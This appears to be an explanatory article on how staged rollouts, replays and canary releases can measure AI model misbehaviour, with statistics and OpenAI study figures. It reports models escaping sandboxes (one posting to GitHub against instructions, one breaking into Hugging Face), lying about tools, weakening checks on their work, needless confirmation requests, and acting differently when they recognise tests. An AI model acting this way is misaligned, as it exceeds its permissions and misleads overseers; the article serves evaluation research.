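# What staged rollouts can and cannot reveal about an AI model's misbehaviour

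## What a staged rollout is and what it is asked to show

A staged rollout is the release of a new AI model in steps, with a decision at each step whether to continue, stop or reverse. The practice comes from software engineering, where companies give an update to a few customers first so that a fault does not reach all of them at once. AI developers also release models in stages because their "offline" tests, run before release on prompts and tasks they picked themselves, cannot fully predict how a model will behave once people use it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the software development cycle, gives this as the reason for releasing models progressively.

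Ten of the practitioners interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) worked at organisations that evaluated new models in stages, usually one to four, and each organisation had its own names for the stages. Here, "candidate model" means the new model under test, and "current model" means the one users already have.

Engineers built these methods largely to catch crashes, slow responses and falling use. The research behind them concerns software that companies judge on engagement or system metrics, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, and little formal work covers applying them to models whose incoming data shift over time. Looking for misbehaviour is further still from their original purpose. Misbehaviour here means model output or action that breaks the developer's stated rules or the user's instructions, while harm means damage to a person or system. Misbehaviour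 often causes no harm, and an answer that breaks no rule can still cause it.

### Who sees the candidate's answers

Suppose a developer has just trained an update to a chat assistant with a million users. One of the developer's rules is that the assistant must never say it has checked a source when it hasn't run a search. Maria, a user, asks the assistant whether she can take two medicines together.

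In a shadow deployment, a user's question goes to both models, but the user sees only the current model's answer. The developer logs the candidate's answer, and a grader (a person or an automated classifier) can then label the interaction as misbehaviour or not. The developer can also run the candidate on stored conversations weeks later, which is called a replay. Users don't see the candidate's answers in either case.

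A canary release gives the candidate model to a small share of real users. The developer might start with 1% of users, which is 10,000 people, and watch for trouble before expanding to 5% and then 25%. Users in the group see only the candidate's answers. The group doesn't have to be random. It could be the users in a single country or the customers who complain least.

An A/B test also gives each person one model, but the developer assigns people at random and compares the two groups over the same period. Maria might have an even chance of reading the candidate's answer. Developers use a canary release to look for a reason to stop the rollout, and an A/B test to estimate how the results differ between the two models. A canary release is also a small A/B test if its group is drawn at random and compared with a matching group on the current model.

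In an interleaved comparison, Maria sees output from both models. The assistant may show her two answers side by side and ask which she prefers, or it may switch between the models from one conversation to the next. Both methods compare her responses to one model with her responses to the other, rather than with other users' responses.

Shadow deployment usually comes first, because it exposes nobody to the model's output. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes following it with either a direct switch or a gradual canary release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a longer sequence: offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode, a limited canary release, and full deployment only after the developer has tested the means of reversing it. Both works concern models that sort or steer traffic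 on computer networks. A chat assistant's users reply to its answers, so the model's next input depends on what it has just written.

### Four questions about misbehaviour

People expect a rollout to show that a model is "safe", which combines at least four separate questions: whether a given misbehaviour occurs, how often it occurs, whether it occurs more often than with the current model, and whether the model harms people. The following sections assess each rollout design on each question, because a design can be good for answering one and useless for another.

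Showing that a misbehaviour can occur takes the least evidence. A single log entry in which the candidate wrote "I checked the interaction database" without running a search proves that it can make this false claim, even if no user saw the answer and the conversation was unusual. Finding no such entry is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the right prompt may never have come up or the grader may have missed the false claim.

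A frequency describes a particular set of conversations. Suppose graders find 30 false claims to have checked something in 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.3%. If those conversations came mostly from programmers, the rate may be far off for people who ask about medicines. And if the graders missed half of the false claims, the true rate is nearer 0.6%.

Whether 0.3% is good news depends on the current model's rate. If the current model does the same thing in 0.6% of conversations, the update halves the problem, and if its rate is 0.1%, the update triples it. The comparison has to hold everything else steady. If a developer compares the candidate's figures for January with the current model's figures for October, the difference may partly reflect seasonal changes in what users ask about, such as more questions about flu in January.

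Statisticians treat such a comparison as a test between two hypotheses, and it matters which one they start from. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment* (2025) gives the usual form for a performance score *s*, in which the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the new model is no better (*s* new ≤ *s* current). Developers release the new model only if the data reject that hypothesis. A developer who applies this test to a misbehaviour rate *m* can easily reverse the burden of proof without noticing. If the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no worse (*m* new ≤ *m* current), a test with too few users will seldom reject it, so the candidate will usually pass because there is too little data.

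Harm happens mostly outside the transcript. Maria may read the false assurance and ring her pharmacist anyway, or she may take both tablets and be fine. To learn whether the new model hurt anyone, the developer would need to know what people did after the chat and what they would have done if they had used the current model.

### Units, random assignment and potential outcomes

Statistics has a standard way of handling that "would have done". It begins with the unit, which is whatever the developer assigns to a model: a message, a conversation, a user, an organisation or a period of time. Official guidance often leaves the choice open. Under *Statement 35* of the Australian government's AI standard, agencies must phase in a new version, and may do so by splitting traffic between the two versions or by starting with a subset of users. These can be different experiments. If the developer splits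 traffic message by message, Maria may get her first answer from the candidate and the follow-up from the current model, and nobody could then say which led her to take the tablets. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, a software company's internal manual for updating its coding assistant, recommends expanding by percentage of "actors". The guide also lets staff exempt customers who cannot switch in time, and results from the remaining customers may not hold for the exempt ones.

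Here the unit is a user, and the outcome is whether that user receives at least one false claim of checking during a week. Each user has two potential outcomes, one under each model, and the candidate's effect on that user is the difference between them. Nobody can observe this effect, because each user spends the week with only one model. The table shows both potential outcomes for six invented users.

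| User | False claim with the candidate? | False claim with the current model? | Model received | What the developer observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | yes | no | candidate | yes |
| Ben | no | no | current | no |
| Chloe | yes | yes | current | yes |
| Dan | no | no | candidate | no |
| Ewa | yes | no | candidate | yes |
| Farid | no | yes | current | yes |

Three of the six users would receive a false claim with the candidate and two would with the current model, so the average effect is an increase of one in six. The developer sees only the last two columns, finds that two of the three users in each group received a false claim, and concludes that the models do not differ.

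Random assignment removes systematic bias, though it does not prevent such an accident. There are twenty ways to give three of these six people the candidate, and if the developer picks one at random, the estimates from all twenty average exactly one in six. With thousands of users in each group, a single assignment will usually give an estimate close to the true value. No such guarantee holds when people choose for themselves. Volunteers for a new model may be more curious, more expert or more forgiving than everyone else, so their outcomes mix the effect of the model with the effect of those traits.

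The table also gives each person only two potential outcomes, so it assumes that Maria's week depends on her own model and not on Ben's. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Without it, Maria could have a different outcome for each of the 64 ways of distributing two models among six people. The developer's decision concerns the full-rollout effect, which is the difference between everyone having the candidate and everyone having the current model. If no user's outcome depends on anyone else's model, the average effect in the table is the full-rollout effect. If Ben reads answers that Maria forwards to him, it may not be. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an industrial checklist, recommends an A/B test for every model change. It also recommends checking beforehand that assumptions such as independence hold, and using a different experimental method where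 they fail.

### Where live tests sit in a release

Live tests come late in the process. After OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily, it described its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Offline evaluations scored the candidate model on its personality and on sets of problems in mathematics, coding and chat. Experts inside the company talked to it, looking for faults that the scores might miss. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Checks for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress than to block a launch. A small number of users received the candidate in an A/B test only after the safety checks.

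That test compared the candidate with the current model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers, and patterns of use. It did not measure how often either model broke a rule. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and in some cases to add an opt-in "alpha" phase. An alpha phase can reveal an unknown fault, but because its users volunteer, it gives a poor estimate of how common the fault will be.

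By late 2026 OpenAI had made use by its own employees a formal stage of its rollouts. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how the stages work. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. During research it runs in isolation. Staff then use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI monitors everything the model does during this stage and uses the results in deciding about release. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also reported an alignment evaluation that could block internal use altogether.

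Developers do not always choose the users for each stage at random. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and then more widely to people working on defence. This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but the behaviour of trusted testers is weak evidence of how other users will behave.

Internal use has already exposed failures that earlier checks missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the task's own materials contained instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had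 seen into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is about as strong as evidence gets that the misbehaviour occurs. However, OpenAI gave no rate, and it compared the model only informally with older ones, which had met the same obstacle and given up.

OpenAI's later overview, *How we measure alignment* (2026), names three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All three are ways of finding misbehaviour, and monitoring can also measure how often it occurs. The overview does not list a randomised comparison with the model that users already have.

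A model can also do harm during an internal step, before any release. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got past its isolation during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most capable future models and keep them for internal use. The rollout of such a model would end with the employees, who are not a random sample of the public and are unlikely to ask the assistant what Maria asked.

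## Shadow deployment on copied or stored traffic

In a shadow deployment, the developer copies Maria's message and the conversation before it, and has the candidate model write an answer that she never sees. Graders label both models' answers, and the developer compares the two misbehaviour rates. Hospitals call the same design a silent trial. A diagnostic model runs on real patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output.

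In a shadow deployment, the candidate and the current model answer the same questions, so differences between users or seasons can't explain a difference in their rates of misbehaviour. Suppose the developer copies 10,000 messages about medicines. Both models falsely claim to have checked a source in 30 cases, only the candidate does so in 15, and only the current model does so in 5. The candidate's rate is 0.45% and the current model's is 0.35%, and the difference comes entirely from the 20 cases where only one model made the claim. Staff can read all 20 in an afternoon. They still won't know whether the candidate would have hurt anyone, because users never saw its answers and so never acted on them.

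With live copying, the candidate receives Maria's message as she sends it. It handles current questions, current search results and peak traffic, so the developer also learns whether it is slow or crashes. With a replay, the developer can run the same stored conversations through every new version of the candidate and check whether a fix works on the exact messages that caused trouble. However, the world may have changed since users wrote those messages, and a web search may return different pages.

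In both live copying and replay, when a user asks a fourth question, the candidate model continues a conversation in which the current model wrote the first three answers.

### How well OpenAI's replays predicted misbehaviour

OpenAI has tested whether a replay can forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenAI's version of replay "deployment simulation". The researchers drew user messages at random from stored ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the next model write the answer. A grader built on GPT-5 labelled the new answers using 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the others covered forms of dishonesty, including "lying about tools", which is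 close to the false claim of checking in Maria's case. After each release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models released between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with the newest, GPT-5.4. The sample excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only the remaining ChatGPT use.

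The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it reconstructed the forecasts afterwards.

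Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content across three launches. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

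Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where its score was zero for every model, so it predicted no direction of change. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 answers, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The table shows how much the errors varied for GPT-5.4, with all figures per 100,000 answers.

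| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

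The second column also serves as a forecast, because a developer could assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation scored better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was not significantly better (p-value 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader finds *K* cases in *N* answers, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better.

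The simulation came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the two forecasts, because they don't know before release which categories will change. But assuming the old rate will continue can never reveal a change, while the simulation clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of changes than for measuring rates.

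A forecast can also fail to warn of an increase. "Calculator hacking" means that a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Anyone who compared that forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it tripled.

The same misbehaviour provides the best evidence that a replay can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. One fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, is little evidence of how many subtler ones such an audit would miss. A replay can therefore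 show that a misbehaviour exists but still misjudge its frequency, as happened by a factor of 21 for a later model.

Even a perfect forecast would not prove that the rates are right, because the same grader labelled the simulated and the real answers. If it missed half of all fabricated facts in both sets, the two rates would still match. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader also relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. A model that learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning would look more honest both in the forecast and after release.

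By December 2026 OpenAI listed deployment simulation among its regular ways of measuring alignment. It does not use the method for the rarest failures, because it does not expect a replay of this size to measure anything that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

### Where the forecast errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the stored conversations differ from those the new model will meet, or because the replay setup differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for its misbehaviour rate when it answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on messages from its own conversations, and *r*(5.4) for its real rate. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

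*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and setup stay the same, so any difference must come from the conversations. In the second, the conversations come from the same release but the setup differs.

The two factors can hide each other by shifting the forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the replay on the model's own conversations gives 10, and the replay on older conversations gives 15. The setup halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is only 25% too low. Fixing the setup alone would raise the forecast to 30, which is 50% too high.

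For GPT-5.4, the setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the setup alone made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the pipeline for generating answers differed from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since corrected. This is more encouraging than if changes in traffic had caused most of the error, because engineers can copy a product more faithfully but can't obtain next month's conversations in advance.

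Nobody can calculate this split before release, because it requires the new model's real conversations. But a developer can check the setup beforehand by replaying the current model and comparing the result with its known real rate. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of 100,000 answers, compared with 56.0 in reality, so the setup missed about a third of the harassment. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have given about 54 instead of 36.5, much nearer the real 63.4. Because replay can undercount in this way, a developer testing whether the candidate is worse should compare its replayed rate with the current model's replayed rate, not its real one.

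Conversations also change as users find new things to do with a model or as its tools change. Williams and colleagues drew their messages from a long period to smooth out seasonal differences. They later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have worked better, partly because misbehaviour rates varied a good deal even while the same model was in use.

### Agents that act on the world

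Suppose Maria asks the assistant to move her pharmacy appointment. If a shadow candidate has access to her real calendar, it will move the appointment even though she never sees its answer. If the developer disconnects the calendar instead, the candidate gets an error where the current model got a confirmation, which may affect the rest of its behaviour.

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using a second language model to simulate the results of the candidate's actions. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4, and replayed the last request of each with GPT-5.5. A single request can involve hundreds of actions, such as opening files, running commands and calling other services. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

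The simulator had access to the original session, so if GPT-5.5 ran a command that GPT-5.4 had run, it got the same result, including any network failure. Reproducing those failures matters because unexpected failures often prompt misbehaviour. The simulator could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up how particular tools had responded in other sessions, and read from network services without changing anything on them.

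To test the result, the researchers showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When GPT-5.4 was the candidate, its simulated misbehaviour rates roughly matched those in employees' actual sessions. GPT-5.5 appeared more misaligned in most categories.

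A model replaying its own sessions is easier to simulate, however, because it tends to repeat actions whose results were recorded. The original session helps less when a candidate model acts differently. If GPT-5.5 probed its sandbox for a way out, and GPT-5.4 had never tried this, the simulator would have to guess the results of the actions that a safety team most wants to see.

### Replays by outsiders

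Outside researchers, who don't have OpenAI's conversations, can replay public ones. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

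Old conversations can predict a new model's misbehaviour better than might be expected. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used conversations of which about two thirds contained at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Even so, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in real use, although nobody had seen the behaviour when users wrote those messages.

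Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for answers that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts if they appear only in its reasoning.

WildChat is much less informative about agents. Errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to learn something useful about how a new model handles requests for violent content, but very little about whether it will pretend to have fixed a program.

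Public records of agents at work could fill part of this gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang graded what the agents had done and did not replay the sessions with a new model. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, such as merging code that nobody had approved. In the staff's sessions the figure was 0.0%, so a forecast based on either collection would have been badly wrong for the other. Different models had worked on different tasks in the two collections, so the difference doesn't show which users or models were responsible.

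### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, gives developers another reason to prefer real conversations to prompts they write themselves. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, often because the user was informally trying out the model or wanted help with school work. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The rate for traditional evaluations was between 98.9% and 100%, whether they tested safety or ability and whether they were public or private. Most of these were recognisable from obvious features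 of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. They looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. A model that decides to obey an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it doesn't believe it is being tested. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment evaluations. In replays, the rates of metagaming and of explicit remarks about being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

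These figures are good evidence that a replay doesn't look like a test to the model. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own release, so the earlier answers were in its own style. In a real forecast, the candidate continues conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier answers, and a sufficiently observant candidate might notice the difference.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) reports that all six models it studied succeeded less often in OpenAI's safety evaluations for agents than in real situations that called for a similar decision, such as what to do when they meet a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the evaluation was testing.

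Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the evaluation's correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning because it thinks the examiner wants the task finished. If so, evaluations can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, and a developer can't correct for the error by assuming that it always runs in one direction.

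Other experiments have found that mentioning a test can change how a model behaves. *WARP*, a study of agents that use web browsers, measured how often an attacker could hijack an agent with instructions hidden in material it reads. On one benchmark, adding a sentence that identified the task as an evaluation cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated sentence of the same length had no such effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

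peralice calls this work very tentative, and it tested one line in one artificial environment. It may also agree with Hsu and Arnesen better than it seems to. A line that says the benchmark measures behaviour gives away part of the objective, and an agent that meets a suspicious instruction in a test can easily guess what the test is for.

The problem appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, from audits that look inside the model as well as at its output. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped one of its choices. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices became better or worse, so nobody knows in which direction to adjust the audit's results.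 Replays avoid much of this difficulty because the developer doesn't have to work out what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

### Why a replay ends after one answer

Suppose that in the stored conversation Maria asked whether she could take her two medicines together, and the current model told her, "Yes, that's fine." She then wrote, "Great, can I have wine with them too?" In the replay, the candidate answers her first question with "What doses are you taking?" The real Maria would have replied with the doses. Her stored message about wine makes no sense as a reply, so the rest of the stored conversation is useless. The developer can stop here or have another language model play Maria, in which case the results depend on how well that model imitates her.

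Live copying has the same limit. Maria's next message will respond to the answer she saw, which came from the current model.

The developer can instead begin the replay at the question about wine, but the conversation then already contains a "yes" that the candidate would not have given. The candidate may correct that answer or go along with it. Either way, the developer doesn't learn how the conversation would have gone if the candidate had handled it from the start.

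Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only one answer at a time, but say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no figures for those experiments, so the claim is hard to assess on its own.

Their split of the forecast errors supports it better. GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier answers and real users' reactions to them, which GPT-5.2's conversations lack. Yet switching GPT-5.4 from one set to the other changed no misbehaviour rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. So for these two neighbouring models, starting from the other model's conversations made the estimates only somewhat less accurate.

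This holds for misbehaviour that a grader can see in a single answer, which is all these graders labelled. A model might make a lonely user dependent on it over twenty answers, none of which breaks a rule. OpenAI's emotional reliance category covers only individual answers that encourage dependence, and even there the forecast for GPT-5.4 was three times too low. The turn limit may have contributed to that error but can't fully explain it, because an error that large must come partly from the setup.

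The reply is also weaker when a new model can do things that the old one couldn't. The long-running model that broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub kept going where earlier models had given up. No agent in the stored sessions from those earlier models had worked on the obstacle for an hour, so a developer could not have started a replay from that point. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and it concluded that a useful evaluation has to match the length of real tasks. Improving the model on evaluations drawn from its failures made it behave more safely in real use, but OpenAI could write those evaluations only after the failures had happened.

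## Canary release to a small share of traffic

In a canary release, real users read the candidate model's answers, reply to them and may act on them. The developer can therefore follow whole conversations, whereas a replay stops after one answer because no real person reads it. Any harm is also real, so the developer starts with few users and expands only while the results stay acceptable.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google checks changes to software, settings and data, which it does hundreds of thousands of times a day. A rollout tool installs the change on part of a service, then sends a separate analysis service a request specifying which part has the change, which part to compare it with, and over what period. The analysis service compares the two on measures such as crashes and failed requests, using at least five minutes of data. It returns a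 pass or a fail, and one failed check fails the whole change. The rollout tool then expands the release, reverses it or alerts a person.

For the chat assistant, the developer might pick two random groups of 10,000 users, give the candidate to one, and keep the other on the current model as a control. A grader labels conversations from both groups. Before starting, the developer writes down what will trigger each decision. It might reverse the release if the candidate makes more false claims of checking than the current model, hold it at 1% if the grader has labelled too few conversations to tell, and otherwise expand to 5%. Fixing these criteria in advance makes it harder for a team that wants to launch to explain away a bad result.

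Google's service checks only whether the changed part is meaningfully worse than the control group. If both models falsely claimed to have checked a source in 5% of conversations, the candidate would pass. A developer that wants to enforce the rule also needs an absolute limit, such as no more than 0.5%, regardless of the current model's rate.

Limits can also loosen over time. Google's service uses earlier releases to identify which checks usually fail for a given system, and it ignores those failures. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release that failed for a good reason, the service will eventually treat the fault as normal and stop flagging it.

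### Why last month's figures are a poor comparison

Without a control group, the developer would have to compare the canary with the current model's past figures, which vary even when the model stays the same. In their study of OpenAI's replays, Williams and colleagues tracked real misbehaviour rates week by week. The median variation while a single model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, but above the 75th percentile, changes between models were larger than variation within one.

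OpenAI had also updated its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, while these models were in use, so some of the variation may come from those changes rather than from what users asked. Either way, an old figure is a poor guide to what the current model would do.

A control group that uses the current model during the same weeks as the canary release helps separate differences between the models from changes in what users ask. Suppose the current model falsely claimed to have checked something in 0.30% of conversations in October, and the candidate does so in 0.40% during a canary release in January. If flu questions have raised the current model's rate to 0.45% in January, the candidate is slightly better, even though it looks a third worse when compared with the October rate.

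The two groups should also contain similar people. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains that Netflix draws both groups at random when it tests a new version of its app. If the developer instead launches in Ireland first and compares Irish users with everyone else, it can't separate the effect of the model from existing differences between Irish users and others. It could compare the change in Ireland with the change in a similar country over the same weeks, but only by assuming that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the new model.

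Even with the right groups, a developer can compare the wrong measure. Lindon and colleagues argue that averages are too narrow for canary tests. In their example, a new version can leave the average delay between pressing play and the start of a film unchanged while making a few people with slow connections wait much longer, and those customers are the most likely to leave. Averages can conceal misbehaviour in the same way. Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, 300 users of the current model receive one false claim each and 30 users of the candidate receive ten each. The average is the same, but someone who gets ten false assurances about medicines is much worse off than someone who gets one.

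### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A canary release limits harm only if the developer reacts quickly, which requires checking the results often. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. When the two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the developer runs it once. If the developer runs it after each of ten equal batches of data, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and with 100 batches it is about 37%. The probability rises because the measured difference between the groups fluctuates by chance, and each check is another opportunity to catch it at a high point.

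Netflix's older canary tool had this problem. Its tests were valid only for a single use, but developers ran them repeatedly in the hope of spotting faults early. According to Lindon and colleagues, the resulting false alarms sent developers looking for faults that didn't exist and could erode their trust in the process. Waiting until the end of the test would have avoided these false alarms but exposed customers to real faults for longer.

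A sequential test solves the problem by limiting the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks the results and whenever it stops. A simple version compares canary and control groups that have had the same number of conversations. If the models are equally prone to false claims, each new false claim is equally likely to come from either group. The developer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for each false claim from the canary group and by 0.5 for each one from the control group.

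If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The developer can therefore update the score after every case and reverse the release as soon as it reaches 20. If the first eight false claims all come from the canary group, the score is already 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. If the candidate makes false claims three times as often as the current model, the score will take roughly 25 cases to reach 20.

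This calculation treats the cases as independent. Six false claims in one user's long conversation are not independent, so the developer should count that user once or correct for the correlation. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) includes such a correction for sequential tests.

Netflix's version is more general, because it compares the whole distribution of a measure between the two groups. It draws a band around each group's observed distribution and raises an alarm if the bands separate anywhere. For *n* observations and a permitted error probability α, a band that is valid for a single look extends this far on either side:

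√[log(2/α) / (2*n*)]

The band that Lindon and colleagues use stays valid at every look, and extends this far:

0.85 × √[(log log(*en*) + 0.8 log(1612/α)) / *n*]

With 10,000 observations and α = 0.05, the first formula gives 1.4 percentage points and the second gives 2.8. Being free to check the results at any time doubles the width of the band here, and a developer would need about four times as much data to make it as narrow as the first.

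A band of 2.8 points works for a delay that Netflix can measure every time someone presses play, but it is too wide to distinguish a false-claim rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. For events such as errors, Lindon and colleagues instead test the time between one event and the next. If usage changes during a long test, they suggest comparing each group's share of the events, as the score above does.

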